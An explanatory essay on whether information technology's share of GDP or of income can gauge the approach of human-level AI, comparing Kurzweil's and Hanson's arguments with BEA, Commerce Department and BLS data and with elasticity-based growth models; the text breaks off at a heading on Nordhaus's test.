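# Information technology's share of the economy as a gauge of the transition to AI

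## Why Kurzweil and Hanson watch computing's share of the economy

Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and IT services. Its share of the economy is the portion of a country's output, or of the income people earn by producing that output, that comes from IT. In the late 1990s the US Commerce Department published estimates of the share to help explain fast growth and low inflation. Two writers on the future of machines have since used such figures to gauge the transition to AI. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on software that reads printed text and recognises speech, took the rising share as evidence that IT was absorbing the rest of the economy. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares the shares of the world's income that go to computers and to people. Because the computers' share is small, he concludes that machines are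 a long way from replacing human workers.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing with them could not tell them from a person. Hanson's median date for human-level AI is roughly 2150, more than a century later.

### Output, income and prices

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up each industry's value added, which is what its output sells for minus what it bought from others, and then adjusting for taxes and subsidies on products. A baker who buys $40 of flour and power and sells $100 of bread has added $60. Adding up every firm's sales instead would count the same flour twice, once when the miller sells it and again in the price of the bread.

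The baker's $60 is also income, part of it wages for the staff and the rest going to whoever owns the shop and the ovens. IT's share can therefore mean two different things. The value-added share is the value added of the industries that produce IT, divided by GDP, and it includes programmers' salaries. The capital-income share is the part of all income earned in production that goes to the owners of IT capital, whichever industry uses it. It excludes programmers' salaries but includes the return on a bank's servers. Kurzweil's evidence is a value-added share. Hanson's argument requires something closer to a capital-income share, because a programmer's salary pays for human mental work.

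The value-added share and the capital-income share both use current prices, which are the prices buyers paid that year. Figures in constant dollars remove inflation. Because computers improve so fast, statisticians also estimate a quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed amount of capability. If this year's $1,000 laptop is twice as fast as last year's $1,000 laptop, spending in current prices has not changed, but the quality-adjusted price has halved and the measured quantity of computing has doubled.

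### Kurzweil's chart and his 18 percent

Page 107 of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chart titled *IT's Share of the Economy*, which plots the share as a percentage of GDP on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil took the numbers from *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, 1998), a U.S. Department of Commerce publication that put the share at 4.2 percent in 1977, 4.5 in 1980, 4.9 in 1985, 6.1 in 1990 and 6.4 in 1993, with an estimate of 8.2 for 1998. These figures cover communications as well as computing. The department's *Information Technology Producing Industries* (1999) defines the category as industries that "produce, process, or transmit information goods and services", plus those that supply the infrastructure of the internet.

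Kurzweil expects computing's share of the economy to keep rising even as its products get cheaper. His argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the capability a dollar buys grows exponentially in any information technology. Other fields can become information technologies too. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) described medicine as having just become one, because researchers now had the genome as data and the cost of reading it had halved every year since 1990. He added that shavers had not yet made the change.

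Kurzweil (2007) argued that spending on computing grows even as its price halves every year, because lower prices open new uses and people more than double their purchases. Nobody bought an iPod fifteen years earlier, for example, when it would have cost $10,000. He reported "18 percent growth in constant dollars every year for the last 45 years". He was answering a worry he attributed to economists, that people would buy only somewhat more computing as it got cheaper, so spending on it would shrink, and an economy made mostly of IT would shrink in dollars too. Kurzweil (2006) had predicted that "Information technology, narrowly defined, will be a majority of the economy by 2020". In 2007 he moved the date to the 2020s.

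If IT revenue grows at Kurzweil's 18 percent a year and GDP grows at 3 percent, both after inflation, IT's share of the economy grows about 14.6 percent a year (1.18/1.03) and doubles about every five years. The White House (2000) put the share at 8.3 percent in 2000. The table projects that figure forward at Kurzweil's rate and at 3.2 percent a year, the pace of his own chart between 1977 and 1998.

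| Year | Share if IT grows 18% a year and GDP 3% | Share at the chart's 1977–1998 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2005 | 16% | 9.7% |
| 2010 | 32% | 11% |
| 2015 | 64% | 13% |
| 2019 | 110% | 15% |

A value-added share cannot exceed 100 percent, so Kurzweil's 18 percent annual growth would have to slow well before 2019. His rate also conflicts with past data. Projecting it backwards from 8.2 percent in 1998 gives a share of about half a percent in 1977, but the Commerce Department's figure was 4.2 percent, so Kurzweil's growth rate and his chart cannot describe the same quantity.

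Kurzweil's 18 percent is probably not growth in the quantity of computing at quality-adjusted prices, because he counted the doubling of capability separately, on top of the 18 percent. That reading would reconcile the two numbers if IT prices fell about 10 percent a year relative to other prices, and the White House did report computer prices falling 12 percent a year between 1987 and 1994 and 26 percent a year in the later 1990s. The rate may instead fit a narrower group of products that started from almost nothing, though he said "information technology of every kind". Under either reading, the rate can't be used to estimate IT's share of the economy.

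Margherio and colleagues give a more conservative figure, with IT accounting for close to 15 percent of the growth in GDP at current prices, nearly double its share of total GDP. If IT keeps contributing 15 percent of each year's growth, its share of GDP will slowly approach 15 percent but never exceed it. For IT to become a majority of GDP, its share of growth would have to keep rising too. That did not happen in the years just before the book appeared. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Digital Economy 2003* (2003) still put IT-producing industries at about 8 percent of GDP.

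Kurzweil also expected the shift towards IT to speed up overall growth. In a 2001 essay he expected growth above 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) compares this with the American record from 2002 to 2024 and finds that growth was that high only in 2004 and 2021. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that GDP misses several trillion dollars of value because it counts free services and cheap, powerful phones for so little. If he is right, IT's share of GDP is also a poor test of his thesis.

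### Hanson's argument from pay

In 1983, as a 25-year-old graduate student, Hanson read about dramatic demonstrations of AI and believed the excitement. He soon left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years in AI research. He later concluded that such demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging from them how far AI still has to go. He therefore wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how impressive the demonstrations seem.

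Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short piece from the days when the text generator GPT-3 was news, proposed to look at pay. His reasoning runs in four steps:

1. In a competitive market, buyers pay for an hour of work or the use of a machine roughly what it adds to output. Total pay therefore shows contribution.
2. If machines took over what people do, the money would go to the machines' owners, and the change would be visible in who earns what.
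3. At present most pay goes to workers. Machines of all kinds receive much less, computers only a small part of that, and AI a small part again. AI's fraction has long been very low and has risen very slowly.
4. So the transition is far off. Hanson's median is about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years.

Economists who expect computing to play a much bigger role often also reason that if human work becomes less important in production, the change should eventually show up in income figures. Fortune (2026) describes a Yale economist's model in which AI can do every task essential to growth. In the model, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and most income goes to the owners of computing resources.

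The weak point is the reverse inference, that computers do little of the work if they earn little of the income, because machines that do a great deal of work very cheaply may also earn little. How income is divided depends on how readily buyers substitute computing for other inputs. Nordhaus (2017), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, treated this question as decisive. From his tests he concluded, much as Hanson did, that growth was not about to accelerate suddenly.

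In the Future of Life Institute's November 2022 podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson said the milestone to watch for is when the income going to computers and software becomes comparable to the income going to human workers, or larger. He added that people should certainly have insurance against losing their wages by then.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson also describes a second way to estimate the date. The first method projects computers' share of income forward until it matches workers' share. The second uses no income data. It compares how far machines have come towards human ability in the past 20 years with how far they still have to go. If the remaining distance is five times the distance covered, the rest will take a century at the same pace. Hanson offered the factor of five only as an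 illustration; his own attempts had given several centuries. Those attempts relied on AI researchers' judgements of progress in their fields, so errors in those judgements would make this estimate wrong but would not affect the income figures.

Hanson tied the 2150 date to the slow rise in income, but he did not show the calculation in that piece, and the date depends heavily on the choice of curve. In the Commerce Department's series, which is a crude measure for this purpose, the share rose by four percentage points between 1977 and 1998. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would reach half of GDP around 2217, but if it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would get there around 2055. Two decades of data from a slowly rising series are hardly enough to distinguish these curves.

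### The growth model behind the argument

The link between pay and automation has an older, mathematical version. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, began with a standard formula for output:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ the general level of technology, $L$ labour, $M$ computers and $K$ all other capital, including education. If the exponents add up to one and markets are competitive, each exponent equals that input's share of income. Hanson let them add up to less than one, which makes each exponent a minimum share. He set labour at 0.25, other capital at 0.5 and computers at 0.02, and assumed computer prices halve every two years. With these values, the economy grows at a familiar 4.3 percent a year.

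Next he allowed for machines that can replace people. The exponents for labour and computers then combine to make 0.27, and growth jumps to 45 percent a year, because a much larger part of production benefits from falling computer prices and the supply of labour can grow as fast as factories can build machines. In this simple version, computers remain a small part of the economy until machines start replacing people.

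Hanson thought the abrupt switch unrealistic, so he added a range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do every job below some border, and people do the rest. In this version, computers' share of the combined income of computers and workers equals the fraction of jobs that computers do. This result is the formal basis for using pay as a gauge, and the milestone from the podcast is the point at which computers do half the jobs. The result depends on the formula's assumption that buyers spend a fixed share of income on each type of job, however cheap the job becomes.

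The same model offers much less reassurance about the speed of the transition. Suppose the human advantage over computers at the 75th-percentile job is three times that at the 25th. Hanson found that computers could go from a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years, if their price halved every two years and output per person grew 22 percent a year. Over those four years, computers become four times cheaper, while wages fall by about a quarter because people are crowding into fewer jobs. A worker then costs three times as much relative to a computer as before, which is enough to offset the threefold difference in human advantage.

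The result depends little on the extraordinary growth rate of 22 percent. With ordinary growth of 2 percent per person, the same equations give six years. The result depends much more on how unevenly the human advantage is spread over jobs. If the gap is a thousandfold, the crossing takes about 22 years. So the slow rise that Hanson projects forward is good evidence only if jobs differ very widely in how hard they are for machines. The income share alone cannot show whether they do, though Hanson may well believe it, given how often he stresses the variety of tasks that people handle.

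Hanson's choice of series has sometimes led him to an earlier date. In the same paper, he cited his own projection from the long history of world growth. Its median estimate was that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one or two years.

### Sudden advances and the price of shares

An old objection to all such gauges is that AI might arrive all at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared a blog with Hanson, argued for a scenario in which a single system in one place improves very quickly. Computers' share of income would then stay low until it was too late for a warning to be useful.

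Hanson replies that progress is rarely lumpy, meaning it seldom comes in a few large pieces. He told AI Impacts that in every field the most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives have improved in many small steps since about 1800. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was a lump, but no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. If human-level AI came as a single leap with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving each year, starting now. The chance for next year is far smaller if it takes thousands of small advances and most are still missing.

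Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI progresses smoothly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reports that AI's abilities across work tasks are rising fast but steadily. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found instead that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Even steady progress would make the gauge only partly reliable. In Hanson's model, computer prices fall smoothly, yet the border between human and machine work still crosses the middle half of all jobs in a few years.

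Hanson's other reply handles that problem better, because it doesn't depend on the income having already arrived. Investors who saw a transformation coming would bid up whatever they expected to profit from it, such as suitable computers, software companies and workers with the right skills. Even a 5 percent chance that Google would be the pivotal company within 20 years could noticeably raise its share price. Hanson argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast that if the transformation were going to reach the whole economy, it should affect the value of computing or technology as a whole, not just a few machine learning firms.

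In 2022 Hanson saw no sign of this. Technology shares had risen less sharply over the previous ten years than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He had also studied about 900 kinds of American jobs from 1999 to 2019 and found that automation had not sped up and that the job features that predicted it had not changed. He mentioned a bet with his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion over roughly a decade. He said that if even $1 billion was in doubt, nobody was talking about a revolution in the world economy.

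That last judgement is now out of date. At the start of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, OpenAI alone had revenue of more than $20 billion a year and was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion. A columnist in The Spectator Australia put American share prices in 2026 at about 41 times average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, against a long-run median of about 16. Only the dot-com bubble has produced a higher figure since 1881. By the test Hanson set in 2022, these figures are much closer to a warning than anything he could see then.

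The AI boom has still not matched the dot-com boom, at least in mood. In UC Irvine's *What would the stock market and economy look like without AI?* (2026), the economist Eric Swanson recalls "a lot more euphoria" around dot-com companies, many of which had no profits. High share prices also have a poor record as an early sign that the economy is changing. In August 2026 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, compared the AI boom with those in railways, electricity and radio, and the internet, where the technology was real but the shares still crashed. Investors in 2000 were betting on a rapid shift of the economy towards IT, but three years later the IT-producing industries' share of GDP was almost unchanged.

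## How the share is measured and whether it has risen

Whether IT's share of the American economy has risen depends on the measure. The investment share, which is annual business spending on IT equipment and software divided by GDP in current prices, reached a record in 2025. The latest reading of the capital-income share, the measure closest to Hanson's argument, is less than three-quarters of its 2000 level. The available figures for the value-added share, which Kurzweil charted, show little change up to 2018, but no continuous series covers the whole period.

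### Business spending on equipment and software

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, publishes the spending figures. BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* puts this investment at $1.7 billion in 1947 and $1,381 billion in 2025. It was 0.7 percent of GDP in 1947, 4.4 percent at the dot-com peak in 2000 and 4.5 percent in 2025, using GDP figures from the Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions* and BEA's *Gross Domestic Product*.

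The share rose unevenly. It went from 1.9 percent in 1977 to 3.0 percent in 1984, barely moved for ten years, and then climbed from 3.1 percent in 1994 to its peak in 2000. By 2005 it had dropped to 3.4 percent, and it did not pass the old peak until 2025. Extending the trend from any one of these periods would have produced a badly wrong forecast for the next.

The share is still rising. In the first quarter of 2026, BEA recorded spending at an annual rate of $1,562 billion, 19 percent more than a year earlier. If GDP was then 3 to 5 percent above its 2025 average, the share was 4.8 or 4.9 percent.

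The share almost certainly rose again in the third quarter. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, and in software at 9.6 percent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Those rates are adjusted for inflation, and computer prices also rose, at a 13.1 percent rate (Baker, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026). GDP in current prices grew at only 5.6 percent (BEA, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). A month later, BEA raised its estimate of AI-related investment (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026).

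The series covers more than IT. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes it as an ad hoc sum of computers, software and "other" equipment, which includes telephone and network gear, medical scanners, measuring instruments and photocopiers. In the last quarter of 2025, businesses spent at an annual rate of $359 billion on this other equipment (BEA, *Private fixed investment*), more than the $326 billion they spent on computers (BEA, *Computers and peripheral equipment*). Software made up the remaining $780 billion or so.

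In 1947 the share consisted entirely of equipment other than computers. BEA's computer series begins in 1959, at $5 million a year, and its equipment series, which excludes software, has the same 1947 value as the combined equipment and software series. Computers and software grew from nothing in 1947 to about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2025.

Spending on computers was 73.3 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to BEA, and that increase made up about two-thirds of the growth in the whole series. Computer spending rose from roughly 0.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2024 to 1.2 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues found that IT investment grew faster in current prices at the start of 2025 than at any time since IBM launched its personal computers in the 1980s.

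The investment share leaves out computers bought by households and governments, the buildings that house data centres, and the fees firms pay to rent computing from cloud companies. More than half of the spending it does count is on software, and the cost of software is mostly programmers' pay. BEA counts even the programs that firms write for their own use, and values them largely by their programmers' wages. So the investment share can rise because businesses are paying more people to write code, which is not the change Hanson is watching for.

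### The output of the IT industries

The Commerce Department put IT's value-added share at 8.3 percent in 2000. BEA now publishes a figure for information-communications-technology-producing (ICT) industries. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) gives their share as 6.2 percent of GDP in 2018, and a Brookings paper gives about 6 percent for a slightly earlier period.

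The 8.3 and 6.2 percent figures are not directly comparable, so the gap between them is not evidence that the share fell. The Commerce Department's category included shops and wholesalers that sold computers, as well as makers of laboratory and measuring instruments, all of which BEA's excludes. Between the two estimates, American statisticians also adopted a new system for classifying industries. Within each series, the share changed little over the short periods covered. The Commerce Department's share was still about 8 percent in 2003, and BEA's was close to 6 percent in both of the years cited.

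The National Academies also put the ICT industries' contribution at over $2.2 trillion, which is inconsistent with the 6.2 percent share. American GDP in 2018 was about $20.7 trillion, so 6.2 percent of it is $1.3 trillion, while $2.2 trillion would be nearly 11 percent. The larger number is probably the industries' total sales, not their value added. The percentage is the one to use because it fits the Brookings figure.

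The Commerce Department and BEA both include telecommunications in their measures, which may hide faster growth in computing. Brookings found that broadcasting and telecommunications was the largest part of the ICT industries but supplied only 14 percent of their growth between 2007 and 2017. Over the same decade, value added in data processing, internet publishing and similar services rose from $65 billion to $264 billion. These amounts are probably adjusted for inflation, which exaggerates the contrast with telecommunications, but IT's share excluding telecommunications may well have risen.

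BEA has also estimated the "digital economy", which adds online shopping and digital media to the infrastructure of computer networks. Brookings cites 6.5 percent of GDP for 2016, and the National Academies cite 6.9 percent for 2017. Those estimates covered only "primarily digital" goods and services, so they left out ride-hailing, for example. BEA later widened the category to include more e-commerce and put it at 10 percent of GDP in 2022. Most of the jump from 6.9 to 10 percent comes from the new definition.

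All these figures sort output by the industry that produces it. A programmer's work counts toward the IT industries' value added at a software company but toward banking's at a bank. If firms hire IT companies for work their own staff used to do, the share rises even if the country does no more computing.

### Why inflation-adjusted shares exaggerate the rise

Inflation-adjusted figures are useful for measuring how much more computing people have, but they are misleading as a measure of IT's share of the economy. Many claims that IT is taking over the economy use these figures.

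Suppose a country spends $100 a year, $5 of it on computing. Ten years later, the price of computing has halved and all other prices are unchanged, but the country still spends $100 a year, $5 of it on computing. Computing's share of spending is 5 percent in both years.

Suppose a statistician values the later purchases at the earlier year's prices. Twice as much computing is then worth $10, alongside $95 of everything else, so computing's share appears to have risen from 5 percent to 9.5 percent (10/105). If the statistician values both years' purchases at the later year's prices instead, the share appears to have risen from 2.6 percent (2.5/97.5) to 5 percent. The percentages depend on which year's prices are used, but either way the share seems to have nearly doubled, even though buyers spent the same fraction of their money on computing in both years.

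BEA's more elaborate method updates the weights every year and expresses the results in the dollars of a reference year, currently 2017, but the distortion remains. BEA's inflation-adjusted investment series, in the DBnomics copy, rises from $379 billion in 2007 to $1,283 billion in 2024. Divided by BEA's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, the share went from 2.3 to 5.5 percent, while in current prices it went from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. In 2025, the inflation-adjusted amount in BEA's *Information processing equipment and software* was $1,488 billion, about $107 billion more than businesses actually spent.

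The same mistake is possible with value added. A table in the Brookings paper lists $835 billion for the ICT industries in 2008 and $1,480 billion in 2017, beside total GDP of $15.6 trillion and $18.1 trillion. These amounts must already be adjusted for inflation, because GDP in current prices was about $19.6 trillion in 2017. Dividing ICT value added by GDP in the table makes the share appear to rise from 5.4 to 8.2 percent, but the same paper cites BEA's share as 6 percent.

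Growth rates cause the same confusion. The National Academies report that the digital economy grew 9.9 percent a year from 1998 to 2017, against 2.3 percent for the economy as a whole. Both rates are evidently adjusted for inflation, since GDP in current prices grew about 4 percent a year. If spending had grown at these two rates, the digital economy's share, which was 6.9 percent in 2017, would have been only 1.8 percent in 1998, during the dot-com boom. The Commerce Department estimated the share of IT industries in 1998 at 8.2 percent. The two categories differ, but not by enough to explain the difference between 1.8 and 8.2 percent.

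The US Commerce Department's 2000 report found that IT industries had accounted for about 30 percent of economic growth since 1995, more than three times their share of the economy, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. That figure is for growth after inflation, but IT's share of the economy changes only with growth in current prices. Margherio and colleagues had earlier put IT's contribution to growth in current prices at about half as much.

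Comparing two inflation-adjusted amounts can also mislead. In *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*, Ma (September 2026) reported that American spending on information processing equipment had overtaken investment in housing, by $752 billion to $748 billion in 2017 prices. Building costs have risen steeply since 2017, so housing was probably still well ahead at the prices people actually paid.

For decades, inflation-adjusted figures have overstated the growth in IT's share of spending because computers kept getting cheaper. In 2026 the error may be reversing. If computer prices keep rising as fast as Baker reports, the same figures will understate that growth.

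### The income of computers' owners

A bank doesn't pay itself rent for its own servers, so nobody can observe directly what the servers earn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) instead estimates the rent that would cover an owner's costs. If a $1,000 server loses 30 percent of its value in a year through wear and obsolescence, and its owner could have earned 7 percent by investing the money elsewhere, the rent has to be $370, of which $300 only makes up for the lost value. The capital-income share is the sum of such rents for all IT capital, divided by value added.

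*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes information technology's share from BLS data for the private business sector. The share was around 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom, rose to 4.3 percent during it, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The paper attributes the fall to a collapse in the price of computing that outweighed the growth in its quantity. The March 2026 draft keeps these figures from the January draft, although other numbers changed.

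The sector excludes government and most non-profit organisations and produces roughly three-quarters of GDP, so 3.0 percent of its value added is about 2.3 percent of GDP. Jones (2026) uses the same chart in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but calls the measure a share of GDP.

The figure is surprisingly low compared with the investment data. In 2024, before the surge, businesses spent nearly 3 percent of GDP on computers and software. Businesses are unlikely to spend more on these assets for years than the assets earn, even before subtracting the cost of replacing old machines. The most likely explanation is that the series covers a narrower group of assets than its label, "IT", suggests, and perhaps leaves out some or all software. If so, part of the fall since 2000 may reflect a shift in spending from machines to software.

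The 3.0 percent also predates the AI boom, since the chart relies on a 2024 BLS release. A rough calculation shows how much the boom could raise it. Spending on computers has risen by about 0.6 percent of GDP. If it stays at that higher level for two years, and the new machines lose value as fast as the server above, businesses will own extra computers worth about 1 percent of GDP. At $370 of rent for each $1,000, these would earn nearly 0.4 percent of GDP, or half a percent of private business value added. The capital-income share would rise to about 3.5 percent, still well short of its dot-com peak. Income responds more slowly than spending, which can double in little more than a year, because income depends on the whole stock of machines.

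### The measures compared

| Measure | Also includes | Earliest | Dot-com boom | Latest | Change since the boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment share (BEA) | Communications, medical and measuring equipment | 0.7% (1947) | 4.4% (2000) | 4.5% (2025); about 4.8–4.9% (early 2026) | Risen, but only since 2025 |
| Value-added share, IT-producing industries (Commerce Department) | Telecommunications, computer shops, instruments | 4.2% (1977) | 8.3% (2000) | About 8% (2003) | Flat to 2003 |
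| Value-added share, ICT-producing industries (BEA) | Telecommunications, broadcasting | About 6% (around 2017) | No comparable figure | 6.2% (2018) | Probably flat to 2018; unknown since |
| Capital-income share (BLS data, private business only) | Coverage of software uncertain | About 3.7% (before the boom) | 4.3% | 3.0% (before the AI boom) | Fallen |

Measured by the capital-income share, Hanson's milestone of computers earning as much as workers is still far off. Jones and Tonetti put labour's share of private business income at an average of 65 percent between 1950 and 2023, more than twenty times the latest figure for computers. Computers moved further from the milestone between 2000 and the start of the AI boom, even as they spread into almost every workplace.

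## Why the share can fall while computing spreads

IT's share of the economy is the price of computing times the quantity people use, divided by GDP:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{price} \times \text{quantity}}{\text{GDP}}$$

Computing can therefore spread into every workplace while its share falls, provided the price drops fast enough. If computing gets 20 percent cheaper in a year, buyers have to buy 25 percent more of it to spend the same amount. If GDP grows 5 percent in the same year, they have to buy 31 percent more to keep the share constant. Kurzweil's forecast of a rising share depends on the quantity bought continuing to grow fast enough to more than offset both falling prices and GDP growth.

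### How strongly buyers respond to lower prices

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5, for example, firms use about 5 percent more computing per worker when computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, link this elasticity to income. They consider firms that choose the cheapest mix of workers and AI capital, meaning the software, data and computers that AI runs on. If $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the rental price of AI capital, the amount of AI capital per worker is proportional to $(w/r)^{\sigma}$. To turn quantities into incomes, multiply by the relative price, $r/w$. AI capital's income relative to labour's is then proportional to $(w/r)^{\sigma-1}$, or in logarithms:

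$$\ln\left(\frac{s_{AI}}{s_L}\right) = \text{constant} + (\sigma-1)\,\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)$$

Here $s_{AI}$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income that go to AI capital and to labour. Cheaper computing lowers computing's share relative to labour's when σ is below one and raises it when σ is above one.

Suppose computing gets 20 percent cheaper relative to wages every year for ten years. An hour's wage then buys about 9.3 times as much computing as before ($1.25^{10}$). The table gives the results for three elasticities.

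| Elasticity (σ) | Computing used per worker | Computing's income relative to labour's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 times as much | Falls to a third |
| 1 | 9.3 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 28 times as much | Triples |

Firms use much more computing in all three cases. With an elasticity of 0.5, each worker has three times as much computing, but the income of computer owners relative to that of workers falls to a third of what it was.

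Hanson's model of jobs corresponds to the middle row, because it assumes fixed spending on each type of job, which implies an elasticity of exactly one. If the true elasticity is lower, computers can take over many jobs and do them cheaply, yet make up a much smaller share of the economy than his model implies.

The formula describes firms that have finished adjusting. Bontadini and colleagues point out that firms have to redesign their procedures and retrain their staff before they can use AI well, so income shares lag behind prices. A low share in a technology's early years may reflect slow reorganisation rather than a low elasticity.

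### Weak links and unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computers' share of income, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as a sign that the elasticity is below one. They explain it with weak links, tasks that are essential to production but improve slowly. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine calculation in statistics and engineering. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. As the calculation becomes nearly free, the person's time stays scarce and keeps its price.

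Jones and Tonetti use a thought experiment to show how tightly weak links can hold back output. They ask what would happen if the economy had unlimited amounts of everything that software does today. With an elasticity of 0.5, output $Y$ depends on software $S$ and on everything else $X$ as follows, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights:

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{a}{X} + \frac{b}{S}$$

Software's share of income, $s$, is the fraction of the right-hand side that comes from software. If software becomes unlimited, $b/S$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $a/X$, which equals $(1-s)/Y$. Output therefore rises to $Y/(1-s)$. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of GDP, so output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent.

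For other elasticities $\sigma$ below one, the factor is $(1/(1-s))^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Jones and Tonetti also apply this formula to half of the work people do, or about a third of GDP, as a rough stand-in for everything a remote worker could do at a computer.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Output with unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% higher | 19% higher |
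| 0.5 | 2% higher | 50% higher |
| 0.75 | 6% higher | 3.4 times as high |
| 0.9 | 20% higher | 38 times as high |

In every row, the unlimited input eventually earns nothing because its price falls to zero faster than its quantity grows. A gauge based on software's income would therefore read zero once software became infinitely plentiful.

The gain in output depends heavily on the elasticity, and economists disagree about its value. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. They cite a survey of earlier studies with a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Those studies compare labour with all capital, not with computers in particular. Nordhaus judged that the elasticity for all capital was close to one. He found evidence that it was above one for information capital, which includes software, though perhaps below one for equipment since 2000. Estimates for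 AI research vary just as widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some imply that computing cannot replace researchers at all, and others that it replaces them easily.

### Automation pushes the share back up

If the elasticity were as low as 0.3 or 0.5 and nothing else were happening, computers' share would have fallen much further than it did. In Jones and Tonetti's data, labour's share of private business income also fell, from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023, so the ratio of computers' income to labour's fell by only about a fifth. If computing became just 10 percent cheaper relative to wages each year, an elasticity of 0.5 would have cut that ratio by 70 percent over the 23 years. At the same rate of price decline, a fall of a fifth implies an elasticity of about 0.9.

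Jones and Tonetti's model offers a way to reconcile these numbers. Better machines lower capital's share of income by making the tasks they already do cheaper. But machines also take over new tasks, which raises capital's share because the money that paid people for those tasks goes to the machines' owners. An elasticity estimated from the whole economy mixes the two effects, so it can be close to one even if the elasticity between individual tasks is much lower.

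To separate the effects, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of private business income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The actual share that year was 42 percent, up from 35 percent in 1950. They estimate that the fraction of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to about four-fifths over the same period. If those estimates are even roughly right, the share of income going to machines is a very poor measure of how much work they do.

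The estimates of automated tasks are the least secure part of this argument. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

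Automation has roughly balanced the fall in prices in the past, but it does not have to. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from the data they produce while working. They improve quickly enough on tasks at the edge of their abilities that automation continues until capital does every task. Capital's share then rises even though the elasticity is below one.

### Three endings that look alike for decades

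Jones and Tonetti also ran their model forward, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. They tried three assumptions about the last few tasks:

- If machines can eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes.
- If about 3 percent of tasks always need people, capital's share falls to zero and labour earns everything.
- If the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share settles at around 36 percent.

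If automation continues at its historical pace, projected output is nearly the same in all three cases for 75 years. Projected income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had never accelerated. The cases differ only in how well machines do the last few tasks, so for much of that time income shares would probably be as poor a guide as output to which case will occur.

Hanson's gauge works worst in the outcome where labour earns everything. Suppose 5 percent of tasks always need people, such as caring for a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class, and machines do the other 95 percent in unlimited amounts. Output would be 20 times as high as before with an elasticity of 0.5, and 3.6 times as high with 0.3. All the income would still go to workers, so computers would never reach Hanson's milestone of earning as much as people, even though machines did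 almost all the tasks.

The forecast of 75 years of similar output assumes that machines keep improving at their historical pace. Jones and Tonetti also considered a scenario in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones updated both forecasts in his May 2026 talk. He put growth in 2040 at about 2.3 percent a year if past trends continue and 13 percent if all machines improve like computers.

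### Nordhaus's test for explosive growth

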